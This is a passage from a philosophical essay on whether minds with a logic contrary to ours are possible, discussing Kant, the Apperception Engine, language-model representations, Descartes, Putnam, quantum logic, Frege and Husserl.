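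The two claims could both be true, but nobody could know both. The same holds for the two halves of the sentence "There is an even number of coins in this jar, and nobody will ever know it." So Kant could suspect that the question is beyond us, admit that he had not found the answer, or say nothing.

It is plausible to attribute the principle to Kant, but the evidence is indirect. Kant says that philosophy studies our own understanding, whose contents cannot stay hidden from us, and Gomes and colleagues extend this to what we can know in philosophy. They also rely on his silence, since they find it hard to believe that he had an answer and did not mention it. But he may have thought that he had given one when he said that the categories extend to every object of sensible perception.

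None of this settles whether there could be logical aliens, because it leaves general logic aside. If we knew that thinkers with another general logic were possible, we would more or less know that thinkers with other categories were possible too, but not the other way round. So B145–6 raises much less doubt about the law of non-contradiction than about the categories.

### Knowing without concepts

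Kant describes one kind of mind to which the categories would not apply. An intuitive understanding, such as God's might be, would produce objects by representing them, without first having to be affected by them. An architect can think of a house in full detail and still have to check whether anyone has built it, but if an intuitive understanding represented a house, the house would exist. In a passage quoted by Gomes and colleagues, Kant says that the categories would have no significance for such a mind, because they are rules for combining material that comes from elsewhere.

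The intuitive understanding is not a counterexample to the claim that all thinkers share our logic, because it does not bring things under general concepts and so makes no judgments and draws no conclusions. It has no use for modus ponens, since it would grasp directly that the hall was cold and would not infer this from an open window. At B71 Kant says that God's knowledge must be intuition and not thought, because thought always involves limitations. He may be wrong about God, but a mind that makes no inferences cannot make them by rules contrary to ours.

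In *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, Bruno describes a metaphysician who claims a similar kind of knowledge without having the ability it requires, and calls her a "transcendental logical alien." Suppose she says she has found the cause of nature as a whole. She can't check this the way we can check whether frost burst a pipe, by finding out whether the cold came before the leak. Bruno argues that without anything to perceive, the categories no longer work as laws of experience, so she has not simply kept our categories and dropped the senses.

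Kant considers a metaphysician who complains that we have no insight into the inner nature of things. He answers that she wants us to know things without senses, and so to be "beings that we cannot even say are possible". Bruno notices that Kant calls the complaint improper and irrational, but not meaningless. Calling her "alien" is slightly misleading if we are looking for a mind with another logic, since she has our logic and concepts and only overestimates what they can tell her.

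### A machine built on Kant's plan

A computer program that Richard Evans calls the Apperception Engine comes closer than any of Kant's imagined beings to a worked example of a mind that orders what it receives without using space as we do. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Evans, a computer scientist, treats the *Critique* as a design for a machine that receives a stream of inputs and has to find an orderly world behind them.

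Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, work through a small example with two sensors, *a* and *b*, each of which can be on or off. Some of the readings over ten steps are missing. Their engine looks for a theory that explains the readings it has and supplies the missing ones.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
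| Sensor *a*, reading | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor *b*, reading | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| Sensor *a*, theory | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| Sensor *b*, theory | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |

A theory has four parts: a vocabulary of objects, properties and relations; a description of the starting state; rules for what follows from what; and constraints on what can be true together. The engine tries increasingly rich vocabularies until it finds a theory that works. Here the vocabulary includes three hidden properties, which we can call phases. Each object cycles through phases one, two and three, and is on in the first two and off in the third. Sensor *a* starts in phase two and sensor *b* in phase one. Running these rules forward produces the last two rows of the table, which agree with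 every reading and fill every gap.

Evans and colleagues think a theory must both agree with the readings and satisfy four conditions of unity, which are meant to capture Kant's idea that experience forms a unified whole. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects at every step. Conceptual unity requires each property to belong to a group of alternatives, such as "on" and "off", exactly one of which is true of an object. Relations must satisfy a similar constraint. Static unity requires everything true at a given step to satisfy all the constraints together. Temporal unity requires general causal rules to connect each step to the next.

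Despite its name, "spatial unity" requires only that every object be connected to every other, at least indirectly. The relations that connect them can be spatial, such as "left of", but they don't have to be. In the example, a single relation connects *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*, and it could mean "is next to", "is wired to" or "is a cousin of". The rules that predict the readings don't use this relation.

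In his chapter for Kim and Schönecker, Evans uses a more demanding substitute, the relation of being in something. A pen may be in a box, the box in a kitchen, and everything in one largest container. From this we can count the pens in the box, but we can't work out whether the pen is to the left of the ruler or how far away it is. Evans argues that this hierarchy of containers is what remains of space once we remove everything peculiar to human perception. It may still keep too much of human perception, since containment is one of our most familiar spatial relations. The looser condition from 2019 is a better model of a being that does not perceive in space.

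Both versions still involve time, since the inputs arrive in order and the rules determine what happens next. The engine therefore models at most the spatial half of what Kant leaves undecided at B72. But it uses a concept of cause without any geometry, which suggests that if our categories depend on how we perceive, at least the category of cause may depend more on time than on space.

The engine's language for stating theories has no word for "not". Instead, a constraint requires each sensor to be either on or off, which rules out its being both or neither. This serves much of the purpose that the laws of non-contradiction and excluded middle serve for us. The engine also needs these constraints to represent change, because a fact persists from one step to the next unless something incompatible replaces it. If no facts were incompatible, the engine would never drop any, so sensor *a* would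 still count as on after it had gone off, and from then on it would count as both.

This illustrates why thinking without any rule of exclusion seems to leave nothing, but it is not independent evidence, because the designers decided that facts should persist in this way and wrote in the constraints. When Evans and colleagues switched off each condition of unity in turn, the engine became noticeably less accurate at predicting readings and filling gaps. They tested it on short sequences, including rhythms, nursery tunes and puzzles from intelligence tests. The results show that the conditions help this program with these tasks, but not that another program or another mind would need them.

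It is also doubtful that the engine perceives or thinks in Kant's sense. In the 2019 experiments, it received its inputs as symbols, so someone else had already divided the world into sensors and readings. Tobias Schlicht, in another chapter of Kim and Schönecker, cites Henry Allison's objection to an earlier reading of Kant as a theorist of information processing. Allison said that such accounts leave out self-consciousness. The engine combines its inputs into one theory, but nothing in its design requires it to be aware of doing so. If Kant's argument for a shared logic begins from a thinker's awareness of its own thinking, the engine has the structure but lacks that starting point.

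### Maps recovered from text

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it is trained only on text, it receives no sensory input, so it might seem to be a natural experiment on whether a system without spatial perception would still arrange things in space.

The best-known early experiment is Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which studied Meta's Llama 2 models. The researchers gave a model the names of places and recorded the numbers that each name produced inside it. They used some of the places to fit a simple formula that turned these numbers into a latitude and a longitude. The formula then gave fairly accurate positions for many of the places they had held back. Similar formulas recovered dates, such as the years when historical figures died.

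The result is impressive, but it is a weak test of Kant's question because the text came from beings who perceive in space. People mention neighbouring towns together, describe journeys between them and write about the same storms. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already shown in 2009, using a much simpler statistical method, that the way newspapers use the names of American cities carries information about where the cities are. A language model could therefore learn where places are from our writing, even if its own way of taking in information had nothing to do with space.

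The method also finds only what researchers look for. Testing a formula for latitude can show that latitude is recoverable from a model's internal numbers, but it won't uncover an arrangement we have no name for. Recovering this information also doesn't show that the model perceives in space. A spreadsheet of latitudes contains the positions of cities, but nobody supposes that it perceives in space.

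A system can do well at a spatial task without having a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but they did much worse when they had to take detours, and the street map reconstructed from their directions contained streets that do not exist. The experiment does not show that language models in general lack a coherent map, since these models learned only from sequences of turns.

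A stronger test would be to train the system on material with no spatial source and see whether it still arranged its objects in something like space. Such material is hard to think of because almost everything we record comes from people and instruments located in space. Developers now often add photographs or video to the training, which makes the problem worse.

### A world inside the model

The experiments on maps treat a language model as a possible source of information about our world. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues instead that a model constructs a world of its own, made of its numerical representations of words and the relations between them. She draws on Kant's idea of synthesis, the activity of combining representations into a whole. For Kant, this whole belongs to a single consciousness, but Fazi says that in a language model it has the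 unity of a structure, not of a self. She does not claim that models copy human thinking, and she reserves judgment on whether they understand anything.

A language model's representations form a "space" only in the mathematical sense. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and two lists are "close" if a calculation on them gives a small result. In the same sense, two customers are close if they buy similar groceries, even if they live in different countries. A world whose contents were related in this way would be a reasonable candidate for one that is ordered but not spatial.

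Fazi relies on Kant's claim that the "I" of "I think" is a logical condition of experience, not a particular person, and infers that it need not be human. That seems right, since Kant talks about other thinking beings. It is a further step to say that it need not be a subject at all. The thousands of entries in a library catalogue also form an organised whole, but the catalogue has no thoughts. Fazi would say that a model differs because it actively produces its structure. But if that is enough, unity loses the connection with self-consciousness that Kant used to explain why a thinker's judgments must fit together logically.

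Fazi reports an objection from the media theorist Shane Denson, who doubts that the model's world is separate from ours. His argument comes from Donald Davidson, who held that we can recognise something as language only if we can understand some of it. Denson's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound plausible. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a battle. We can call this a mistake only if we take the statement to be about the battle, and so about our world. If it were about some other world, the date of the battle in ours would not make it false.

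Fazi replies that the output is plausible and mistaken only from the human reader's point of view. The model continues the text in the most probable way, and she says that from its own point of view, its outputs are true as long as they cohere with its representations. She compares this to a visit from extraterrestrials, who would still have their own world even if we managed to build a shared one with them.

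Fazi is right that calling an output a mistake does not show that the model was trying to get it right. We also call a broken thermometer wrong, but we do not conclude that its readings are true in a world of its own, and it is unclear why we should conclude this about the model. If truth were only coherence with a system's own representations, a model that consistently gave the wrong year would be as right as the historian who corrected it. Denson's objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that the outputs are true in the model's world, but not against the more modest claim that the model organises words very differently from how we do.

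The modest claim does not support the idea of a mind with another logic. A mind's organisation might be non-spatial, and we might be unable to picture it, but its statements could still contradict or agree with one another by the same standards we use.

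## A God who could have made contradictions true

Perhaps we cannot conceive of a mind with contrary laws of logic only because of how our own minds are made. If so, such a mind may still be possible. Some theologians and philosophers encountered this objection when asking what an all-powerful God can do, and it later came up again in arguments about what science might discover.

### A table nobody could build

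The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asked what it means to say that God can do everything. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) quotes his answer. If it means only that God can do whatever is in God's power, the claim is trivial, since a snail can also do whatever is in a snail's power. Aquinas therefore says that God can do everything that is absolutely possible, which means everything whose description combines compatible terms. Socrates can sit, for example, but a man cannot be an ass, because the terms "man" and "ass" are incompatible. A contradiction is not possible in this sense, and Aquinas thinks it is better to say that it cannot be done than that God cannot do it.

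Suppose a customer orders a table whose top is both round and square. The carpenter's failure to deliver it doesn't show a lack of skill, because there is no such table for a better carpenter to build.

Conant thinks Aquinas's wording tends to undermine his claim that the absolutely impossible doesn't limit God. We picture the possible things inside a circle, where God is free to act, and the absolutely impossible ones outside it. But if there is something outside the circle, the circle seems to limit God after all. Aquinas needs there to be nothing outside, so that "what even God cannot do" doesn't describe anything. He comes close to saying this, but he also distinguishes what is impossible for some particular power from what is impossible absolutely, which makes the absolutely impossible sound like the same kind of thing, only further out of reach.

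Descartes, in his *Correspondence*, declines to say that anything is beyond God's power. In 1630 he tells the scholar Marin Mersenne that God laid down the eternal truths, such as those of mathematics, as a king lays down laws in his kingdom. He adds that God was as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as he was not to create the world. In a 1644 letter to the Jesuit Denis Mesland, Descartes extends this to logic, arguing that nothing compelled God to make it true that contradictories cannot be true together, so God could have done the opposite. Four years later he writes that he would not venture to say God cannot make an uphill without a downhill, or make one and two not add up to three. He says only that God gave him a mind that cannot conceive of such things.

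Descartes still calls the eternal truths necessary. He explains to Mesland that willing something to be necessary is different from having to will it. Similarly, a parliament can make a tax compulsory without being compelled to.

Descartes thinks that willing and understanding are a single act in God, so his God does not reason by a rule that contradicts ours and is not a logical alien. The logical aliens would be creatures in another creation. Descartes does not describe any, but he says that God made our minds able to conceive as possible just what God wanted to be possible. If God had made some contradictions true, he could also have made minds able to conceive them as possible.

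### Touching a mountain

Descartes admits that we cannot understand how contradictories could be true together, but he thinks we can know something without understanding it. He compares this to touching a mountain, which we can do even though we cannot put our arms around it as we could a tree. Grasping something means embracing it in thought, but knowing it only requires touching it. He argues that since God is the author of everything, and the eternal truths are something, God is their author.

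People often have good reason to believe things they do not understand. Someone who knows no physics can believe, on a physicist's word, that lasers can cool a gas. The physicist understands how this works, and the other person could learn more about it. But we lack no such information about the statement that a box is both empty and not empty. We already understand both halves, which is how we know that each rules out the other.

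Descartes could reply that what we touch is God's unlimited power, and that the possibility of true contradictions follows from it. This reading is fairer to his image, which he introduces to explain how we can know that God is infinite. But Aquinas also believes that God's power is unlimited. He denies that a contradiction describes anything for that power to do. If he is right, God's power does not extend to contradictions but is still unlimited. So we cannot learn which of them is right by touching God's power in thought.

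Descartes sounds much like Aquinas in a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More. He says it is no defect in God's power that God does not undo what has been done, because we conceive of undoing it as altogether impossible. He also says that our mind is not the measure of reality, but should be the measure of what we assert or deny. This rule forbids us to say that God could not have made contradictions true, and it seems also to forbid us to say that he could have.

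Interpreters disagree about which of these Descartes meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Modal Metaphysics*, Jonathan Bennett noticed that in several important passages Descartes says only that we should not say that God cannot do these things. The letter to Mesland is harder to read this way, because Descartes says outright in it that God could have done the opposite. The encyclopedia interprets the next few lines as withdrawing that claim. In its translation, Descartes says that "even if this be true" we should not try to comprehend it. But Bennett translates the phrase as "even though this is true", which does not withdraw the claim.

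Harry Frankfurt takes the bolder statements at face value. On his reading, the eternal truths are as contingent as any others and seem necessary only because of how human reason works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Descartes could not then know that God has this unlimited power, since he would have learned it from human reason. Edwin Curley avoids much of this difficulty by reading Descartes as saying that the eternal truths are necessary, but that God could have made them not necessary. Logic can then be a reliable guide to the world God actually made. But this reading puts an odd restriction on an all-powerful God, who could make two and two fail to equal four only by first stopping the sum from being necessary.

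Lilli Alanen thinks that no possibilities or necessities exist before God acts, and that we should not try to explain God's power in terms of them. The encyclopedia considers another reading, in which God's will is eternal and cannot change, and he never created the possibility of different eternal truths. If either reading is right, Descartes is not asking us to believe that contradictions could have been true, and he cannot be cited in support of logical aliens.

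### Deciding and being made to believe

Leibniz thought that Descartes had left God with no reason for what he wills. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, which Conant quotes, he argues that every act of will presupposes a reason. If things were good only because God chose them, God would deserve as much praise for doing the exact opposite. Leibniz says that the truths of metaphysics and geometry also follow from God's understanding and not from his will. Because they come from his own understanding, they don't bind him from outside, just as a doctor who knows which drug will cure her patient is no less free than one who picks a drug at random.

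Descartes denies that God needs a reason that comes before his choice, because he regards willing and understanding as one act in God. But a related difficulty remains. For God to settle that contradictories cannot be true together, his decision must exclude the opposite decision, and it need not do so unless the law of non-contradiction already holds. Descartes wants God's decree to explain why the law holds, but the decree seems to presuppose it. This argument would not persuade someone who doubted the law, because it uses the law, but Descartes does not doubt it.

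Kant's objection is about us rather than God. At B167–8 in the *Critique*, he considers the idea that our Creator implanted certain dispositions of thought in us and made them agree with the laws of nature. In the translation that Conant quotes, Kant says that this is "exactly what the skeptic most desires", because I could then say only that I am made in such a way that I cannot think otherwise. Kant is discussing the categories, such as cause, but Conant argues that the point applies to logic too. A hypnotist might make me unable to believe that today is Tuesday. If my inability to believe that my keys are both in my pocket and not in my pocket is also just a disposition that somebody gave me, I can learn something about myself from it, but nothing about my keys.

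Descartes could answer that God is not a deceiver and would not implant false principles in us. But in a letter of 1643, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says we know that God cannot deceive because the idea of a deceiving God implies a contradiction. If contradictions do not limit what God can do, it is hard to see why this one should.

Kant shows that the implanted view has consequences that are hard to accept, but not that it is false, since the sceptic may be right. The sceptic can also raise the same objection to Kant's own argument that all thinkers share our logic. That argument began from how I must represent other thinkers, and "I must represent them so" sounds rather like "I am so constituted that I cannot think otherwise".

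### A straight line that comes back

In the twentieth century, some philosophers gave future science the role that Descartes had given to God. According to Conant, they thought it presumptuous to say that science would always keep our present logic merely because we could not imagine it doing otherwise. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam held this view for a time, under the influence of W. V. Quine.

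In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, Putnam (1978) looks back on his earlier view that it could be rational to give up any truth, including the truths of logic. Some truths seem immune to revision because no single observation could refute them, and we can imagine giving them up only once someone has worked out a whole new theory. Putnam calls these truths contextually a priori, meaning that their special status is relative to what we know at the time.

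Putnam's main example was geometry. It once seemed inconceivable that anyone could travel in a straight line and return to where they started. But an ant that walks straight ahead on a globe does come back. Mathematicians described three-dimensional spaces where the same thing happens, which are finite but have no edge, and Einstein's general theory of relativity made the geometry of our own space a question for physics. Putnam thought it quite probable that the universe is finite in this way. Cosmologists have not settled whether it is, but physicists accept that space near a massive body departs from Euclid's rules, which is enough for Putnam's example.

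The example is less helpful to someone who wants to revise logic. Putnam points out that Nikolai Lobachevsky regarded the geometry of actual space as an empirical question in the nineteenth century, long before Einstein. Mathematicians could also model a non-Euclidean world inside Euclidean mathematics, as a curved surface in a space of four dimensions, which shows that the new geometry is consistent if the old one is. People who found the returning line inconceivable could not picture it, but they had not found a contradiction in it. Nobody could offer the same reassurance about a true contradiction. At best, its defender could show that it does not imply every other statement.

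Geometry is therefore better evidence that spatial intuition can mislead us than that logic can. This partly supports Kant's decision to treat intuition and logic differently. But it is also awkward for him, because he thought we could know, before experience, the geometry of the space we perceive. It also gives everyone a reason not to rely on the mere feeling that something is inconceivable, in geometry or in logic.

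### "Or" in quantum logic

Quantum mechanics offers a closer parallel, because the principle in doubt is a law of logic. The distributive law says that from "P, and either Q or R" we may infer "either P and Q, or P and R". For example, if Ann is at work and is on either the first or the second floor, then either she is at work and on the first floor, or she is at work and on the second.

A silver atom behaves like a tiny magnet. A physicist can test it sideways and find that it points left or right, or test it vertically and find that it points up or down. Suppose she has prepared an atom so that a sideways test is certain to give "right". Let P be "it points right", Q be "it points up" and R be "it points down".

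In 1936, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for such statements, which in this simple case we can draw on a sheet of paper. Each statement corresponds to a line through the centre of the sheet. Q is horizontal, R is vertical, and P is the diagonal halfway between them. These are directions on the diagram, not in the laboratory. An arrow from the centre represents the state of the atom, and a statement is true when the arrow lies along its line. Joining two statements with "and" gives whatever their lines have in common. Joining them with "or" gives the smallest line or plane through the centre that contains both, which for two different lines is the whole sheet.

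Our arrow lies along the diagonal, so P is true. "Q or R" corresponds to the whole sheet, so it is true as well, and so is "P and either Q or R". But the diagonal meets the horizontal line only at the centre, where there is no room for an arrow, so "P and Q" is false. "P and R" is false for the same reason. Joining these two with "or" still gives only the centre, so "either P and Q, or P and R" is false. The distributive law therefore leads from a truth to a falsehood.

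Putnam had argued that the proper interpretation of quantum mechanics requires us to give up the distributive law, and he does not retract that view in the 1978 paper. Even if he was right, the law of non-contradiction survives. If P is represented by a line, "not P" is the line at right angles to it. The two meet only at the centre, so "P and not P" is never true.

It is also doubtful that the word "or" has kept its meaning. In the example, "Q or R" is true although neither Q nor R is. If a receptionist told us that Ann was on the first floor or the second, and we then learned that she was on neither, we would not take this as evidence for a new law of logic. Putnam could reply that somebody might have made the same objection about "straight line", although relativity did more than change how we use that phrase. But the explanation with lines and arrows used "and" and "or" in their ordinary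 senses, as does the mathematics in which physicists state the theory. Quantum logic lets us say more about the atom, but it does not show that we could do without ordinary logic.

### One truth that nobody could rationally give up

By 1978, Putnam had come to think that his earlier view had at least one exception. He called it the minimal principle of contradiction: not every statement is both true and false. Rejecting it would mean accepting that every statement is both.

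Putnam asks what new theory could lead us to accept that every statement is both true and false, as relativity led us to give up Euclid. Before Einstein, nobody could have said what the new physics would contain, but we already know that this theory would consist of every statement together with its negation. It would include the claims that the earth is round and that it is not. It would also predict that my hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither number. Nobody could later find a better theory with this consequence, because every theory with this consequence is the same one.

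Putnam describes a box containing a sheet of paper to show that the problem goes beyond a failure of imagination. If he predicts that the paper will be a shade of red that nobody has ever seen, we cannot picture the color, but we understand the prediction and could find it correct. If he predicts that the paper will be red and not red, in the same sense and all over, he has not made a real prediction. Putnam says that this sentence is still intelligible, unlike a string of invented words, but that it "simply asserts what cannot possibly be the case."

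He doesn't think we learn the minimal principle by observation. I might seem to verify it by counting the fingers on my hand and seeing that "it has five fingers" is true and not false. But I could discover that the hand was plastic, or be too drunk to count, without wondering whether the statement was both true and false. He also doesn't think that convention makes the principle true. If every statement were both true and false, it would be both true and false that we had established the principle by convention. A convention can settle something only if the principle already holds. Descartes's God faced the same difficulty with his decree.

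Putnam also discusses an argument that he traces to Aristotle and a seminar by Saul Kripke. According to this argument, the laws of logic are so central to our thinking that they define what counts as a rational argument, so nobody could argue us out of all of them. Putnam accepts this, but he says it does not explain how we know that nobody will ever simply see a patch that is both red and not red.

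The minimal principle is much weaker than the law of non-contradiction. It excludes a being that accepts every statement. Such a being could hardly plan a journey, since it would expect every road both to lead to the town and not to. But it doesn't exclude a being that accepts one contradiction about one box and otherwise reasons much as we do. Descartes's God could also have made a few contradictions true without making every statement both true and false. So even if Putnam's argument succeeds, it rules out only the most extreme logical alien.

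In a note of February 1977, published with the paper, Putnam says that he no longer accepts its conclusion. He distinguishes denying a statement from giving up the concepts in it. We could never rationally say that every statement is both true and false, he argues, but we might give up our concepts of truth and falsity, as intuitionists propose to do in favor of a concept of proof. In a second note, added by December, he says that this reasoning fails. Suppose we can give up the principle that not every statement is both true and false only by giving up the classical concepts of truth and falsity. Then we can never rationally give up the statement that if those concepts do not have to go, the principle holds. He also says that it could never be rational to adopt a rule that allows us to infer anything from any premises, or from none. He left both notes in print to show that he was torn.

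### A sentence without a sense

Putnam changed his position again in "Rethinking Mathematical Necessity", a later paper that Conant discusses. Drawing on Kant, Frege and Wittgenstein, he holds that we have not yet given the denial of a logical law a sense in which it could be true or false, so we do not first understand it and then reject it as false. He stops asking whether such a law could be revised because he thinks nobody has made clear sense of the question.

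If the words "a true contradiction" do not describe anything, then they do not describe something God is unable to do, and his power is not limited, as Aquinas needed. But then we also cannot call true contradictions impossible, if that means we have understood what they would be and found that they cannot occur.

Putnam's earlier remark that contradictions are intelligible is hard to dismiss. We understand "the paper is red and not red" well enough to draw conclusions from it, just as we do with "there is a largest prime number". A defender of the later view can reply that we still do not know what it would be for the sentence to be true. But if the later view denies only that we know this, it is much closer to the 1978 view than it first appears.

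The two views still differ over whether a contradiction could later be given a sense. "A straight line that returns to its starting point" would once have sounded like nonsense to most people, but mathematicians gave it a sense by describing spaces that contain such lines. On the later view, we cannot rule out that somebody will do something similar for "red and not red". But until somebody does, Descartes has not pointed to a possibility beyond our understanding, because nobody has said what the possibility is. Conant reaches a similar conclusion about the beings Frege imagined, whose laws of thought contradict ours.

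## Frege's beings with contrary laws of thought

The German philosopher Benno Erdmann gave the laws of logic much the same standing as Descartes had, but without appealing to God. In his *Logik* of 1892, he held that we cannot help thinking by these laws, because our thinking presupposes them. But he thought they were necessary only as long as our minds stay as they are, and that we cannot rule out minds of another kind. He also held that a judgement is true if it is valid for everyone, and that it is valid for everyone ultimately because those who judge agree about it.

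Gottlob Frege replied a year later in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), where he criticises psychological accounts of logic at length, Erdmann's in particular. He was trying to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone, so if logic described human habits, the multiplication table would describe them too.

One of Frege's examples is the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself. If logical laws are psychological, this law must mean something like "people in 1893 find it impossible to acknowledge an object as different from itself". Frege points out that the law isn't about people or a particular year. If a fever had made people in 1893 deny that objects are identical with themselves, the psychological claim would have been false, but the law would still have been true. Frege insists that "being true is different from being taken to be true", however many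 people agree.

### An unknown type of madness

Frege then imagines beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and often lead them to opposite results. They might hold up a coin and deny that it is the same as itself. He thinks a psychological logician could only say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege himself responds, in the translation that Conant quotes, that "we have here a hitherto unknown type of madness". Anyone who takes the laws of logic to be laws of truth will ask who is right. The psychological logician cannot ask this, because doing so would mean recognising laws of truth that are not laws of psychology.

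Frege seems to treat these beings as possible but wrong. He says that although we cannot reject the law of identity, we can suppose beings who do. But we cannot suppose that they are right to reject it, or doubt whether we or they are right. Yet he also says that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think if one is to think at all. If the beings do not think, it is hard to see how they could be wrong, since being wrong seems to require having thoughts.

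Frege does not try to prove to the beings that they are mistaken. He says that within logic, we can justify a law only by deriving it from other laws, and that where this is impossible, logic provides no justification. The beings could call us mad in return. Frege is arguing against Erdmann, who accepts the law of identity but also calls it valid only for us. Frege compares this to trying to jump out of one's own skin. Someone who accepts that every object is identical with itself already disagrees with anyone who denies it.

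Erdmann could record which sentences each group accepts without asking who is right. Conant thinks this leaves him with two options. If Erdmann says that the beings' judgements conflict with ours, he needs an idea of incompatibility that does not come from either group's habits. If he says only that their noises differ from ours, he has not described anyone thinking by other laws. Erdmann also has trouble stating his own theory, because he claims to survey both ways of thinking from outside but says that nobody can step outside their own.

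This is a good argument against someone who wants a purely psychological account of disagreement. It is weaker against someone who uses our logic to describe the beings but says that they do not follow it, just as an accountant can use correct arithmetic to describe a set of books in which every sum is wrong.

### Truth for a species

Edmund Husserl criticised Erdmann at greater length in the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He attacked the idea that truth is relative to a species and depends on how its members' minds work. Suppose it is true for humans and false for Martians that seven is a prime number. If we and the Martians are considering the same judgement, then it is both true and false, and Husserl says the meanings of "true" and "false" rule this out. If they are considering a different judgement, or mean something else by "true", then they do not disagree with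 us and only use words differently.

The relativist can answer that "true for humans" and "false for Martians" might be compatible, just as the same coat can be large for a child and small for an adult without contradiction. Husserl would reply that truth does not work like size, and that "true for us" is either confused or another way of saying "believed by us". He is right about what "true" ordinarily means, but a relativist may want to replace the ordinary word, and an appeal to its meaning cannot show that replacing it would be wrong.

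Another of Husserl's arguments is harder to answer. The relativist explains a species' truths by how its minds are made, which is a fact about the world. But on his view, even the claim that there are humans with minds of a certain kind is true only for some species. It might be true for Martians that there are no humans. If the relativist says that there really are humans, he relies on a truth that does not depend on any species. If he says only that there are humans for us, his explanation is circular, because it uses the way our minds are made to explain why it is true that they are made that way. This objection applies to Erdmann, who wanted to explain truth by how people judge. A relativist who offered no explanation could avoid it, but he would have little to say about where logic comes from.

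Neither argument shows that Martians who reject our logic are impossible. If our laws are true without qualification, it follows only that such Martians would be mistaken. Husserl accepted this. Against Erdmann's claim that nobody can deny the laws, he pointed out that Hegel and others had denied the law of non-contradiction, and that some mad people, who are still human beings, might deny it too.

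### Mad thinkers or no thinkers

Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker argue that Frege never meant the laws of logic to define what counts as thinking, and that his imagined beings do think, though terribly. At the other extreme, David Cerbone and Conant find in Frege the idea that nothing contrary to logic is a thought. Cerbone says that this idea cannot be reconciled with Frege's claim that the laws prescribe how we ought to think, because they would have nothing to forbid if illogical thinking were impossible.

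Part of the disagreement is about the word "thinking". Frege often uses it for grasping a thought, which means understanding something that could be true or false. Judging is the further step of acknowledging that the thought is true. A juror can understand the claim that the gardener had the key before she decides whether to believe it. The laws of logic cannot forbid us to grasp contradictions, because we have to understand a contradiction to reject it. So they must guide judging, and Frege says at one point that "laws of judgement" would be a better name for them than "laws of thought".

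Dirk Greimann, who defends a normative reading, argues that the beings must be able to think, because Frege calls them mad and credits them with laws of thought. He adds that for Frege, thinking is only grasping thoughts, which one can do without obeying logic. The second point does not settle much, since a defender of the constitutive view can say that the beings grasp thoughts but never judge. The first is better, and Frege's question about who is right supports it, because he asks whose laws of "taking-to-be-true" agree with the laws of truth. This suggests that the beings do take things to be true, as we do when we judge. But Frege may only be describing the beings as his opponent would.

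Defenders of a constitutive reading have evidence too. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege doubts whether someone who denied the basic propositions of arithmetic could still think. In the foreword of 1893, he says that when we judge, we must acknowledge a law such as identity or else throw our thinking into confusion and finally give up judging. But he presents this as something one can say on stepping outside logic, and adds that he neither disputes nor endorses it.

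Frege may be uncommitted only about the start of the sentence, where he says that our nature and circumstances force us to judge. He would then still hold that anyone who judges must acknowledge the law. But his remark follows the whole sentence, and he gives no sign that it applies to only half of it. His readers also quote his phrase about judging without judging, or washing the fur without wetting it, as if it described beings who reject logic. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, he uses it to describe the attempt to say what things are like independently of reason.

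A milder reading avoids Cerbone's conflict by requiring only that someone who judges acknowledge the authority of the laws, even if they sometimes break them. This is close to William Taschek's test that thinkers must be able to recognise their logical mistakes. Frege's beings reject the law on principle, so on this reading they do not judge at all. The reading makes sense of both the "ought" and the threat of ceasing to judge. But Frege said that beings who reject the law do not do so rightly, and if they do not judge, he cannot mean that they judge wrongly. Giving his remark some other meaning seems strained.

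Joan Weiner and Walter Pedriali start from what the beings understand. If a being said "the shop is open" and always inferred from this that the shop is not open, we would doubt that it meant "open", or perhaps "not", in our sense. Pedriali concludes that without the basic laws, there would be no thoughts for anyone to have. This explains why a general rejection of logic looks more like a failure to understand than a false belief. The argument is less convincing for a being that understands "the coin is in the box" and "the coin is not in the box" much as we do, and whose only mistake is to suppose that both could be true. That being seems to have both thoughts but be wrong about how they are related.

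Frege himself is an awkward case for the strict constitutive view. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, implies that two concepts have the same collection of things falling under them if exactly the same things fall under both, and different collections otherwise. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Frege's axiom allows such a class, so his system was inconsistent. He had reasoned carefully for years from a proposed law of logic that led to a contradiction, yet nobody concludes that he was not thinking. He recognised the mistake when Russell explained it, so he passes Taschek's test, but his imagined beings would not.

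On the whole, the passage about madness fits a normative reading better, and the remarks about ceasing to think fit a constitutive one. Linnebo (2003), in *Frege's Conception of Logic*, argues that Frege began closer to Kant's view of logic than most people recognise and gradually moved away from it. If so, some of the conflict may come from combining passages he wrote years apart, but the 1893 foreword contains both kinds.

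### A law that nobody could judge to be true

Conant thinks the conflict goes deeper than Frege's choice of words. For Frege, to grasp a thought is to face the question whether it is true, and we can usually understand the question before we know the answer. If a sentence raises no such question, it expresses only a mock thought, which Frege says is no more a thought than stage thunder is thunder.

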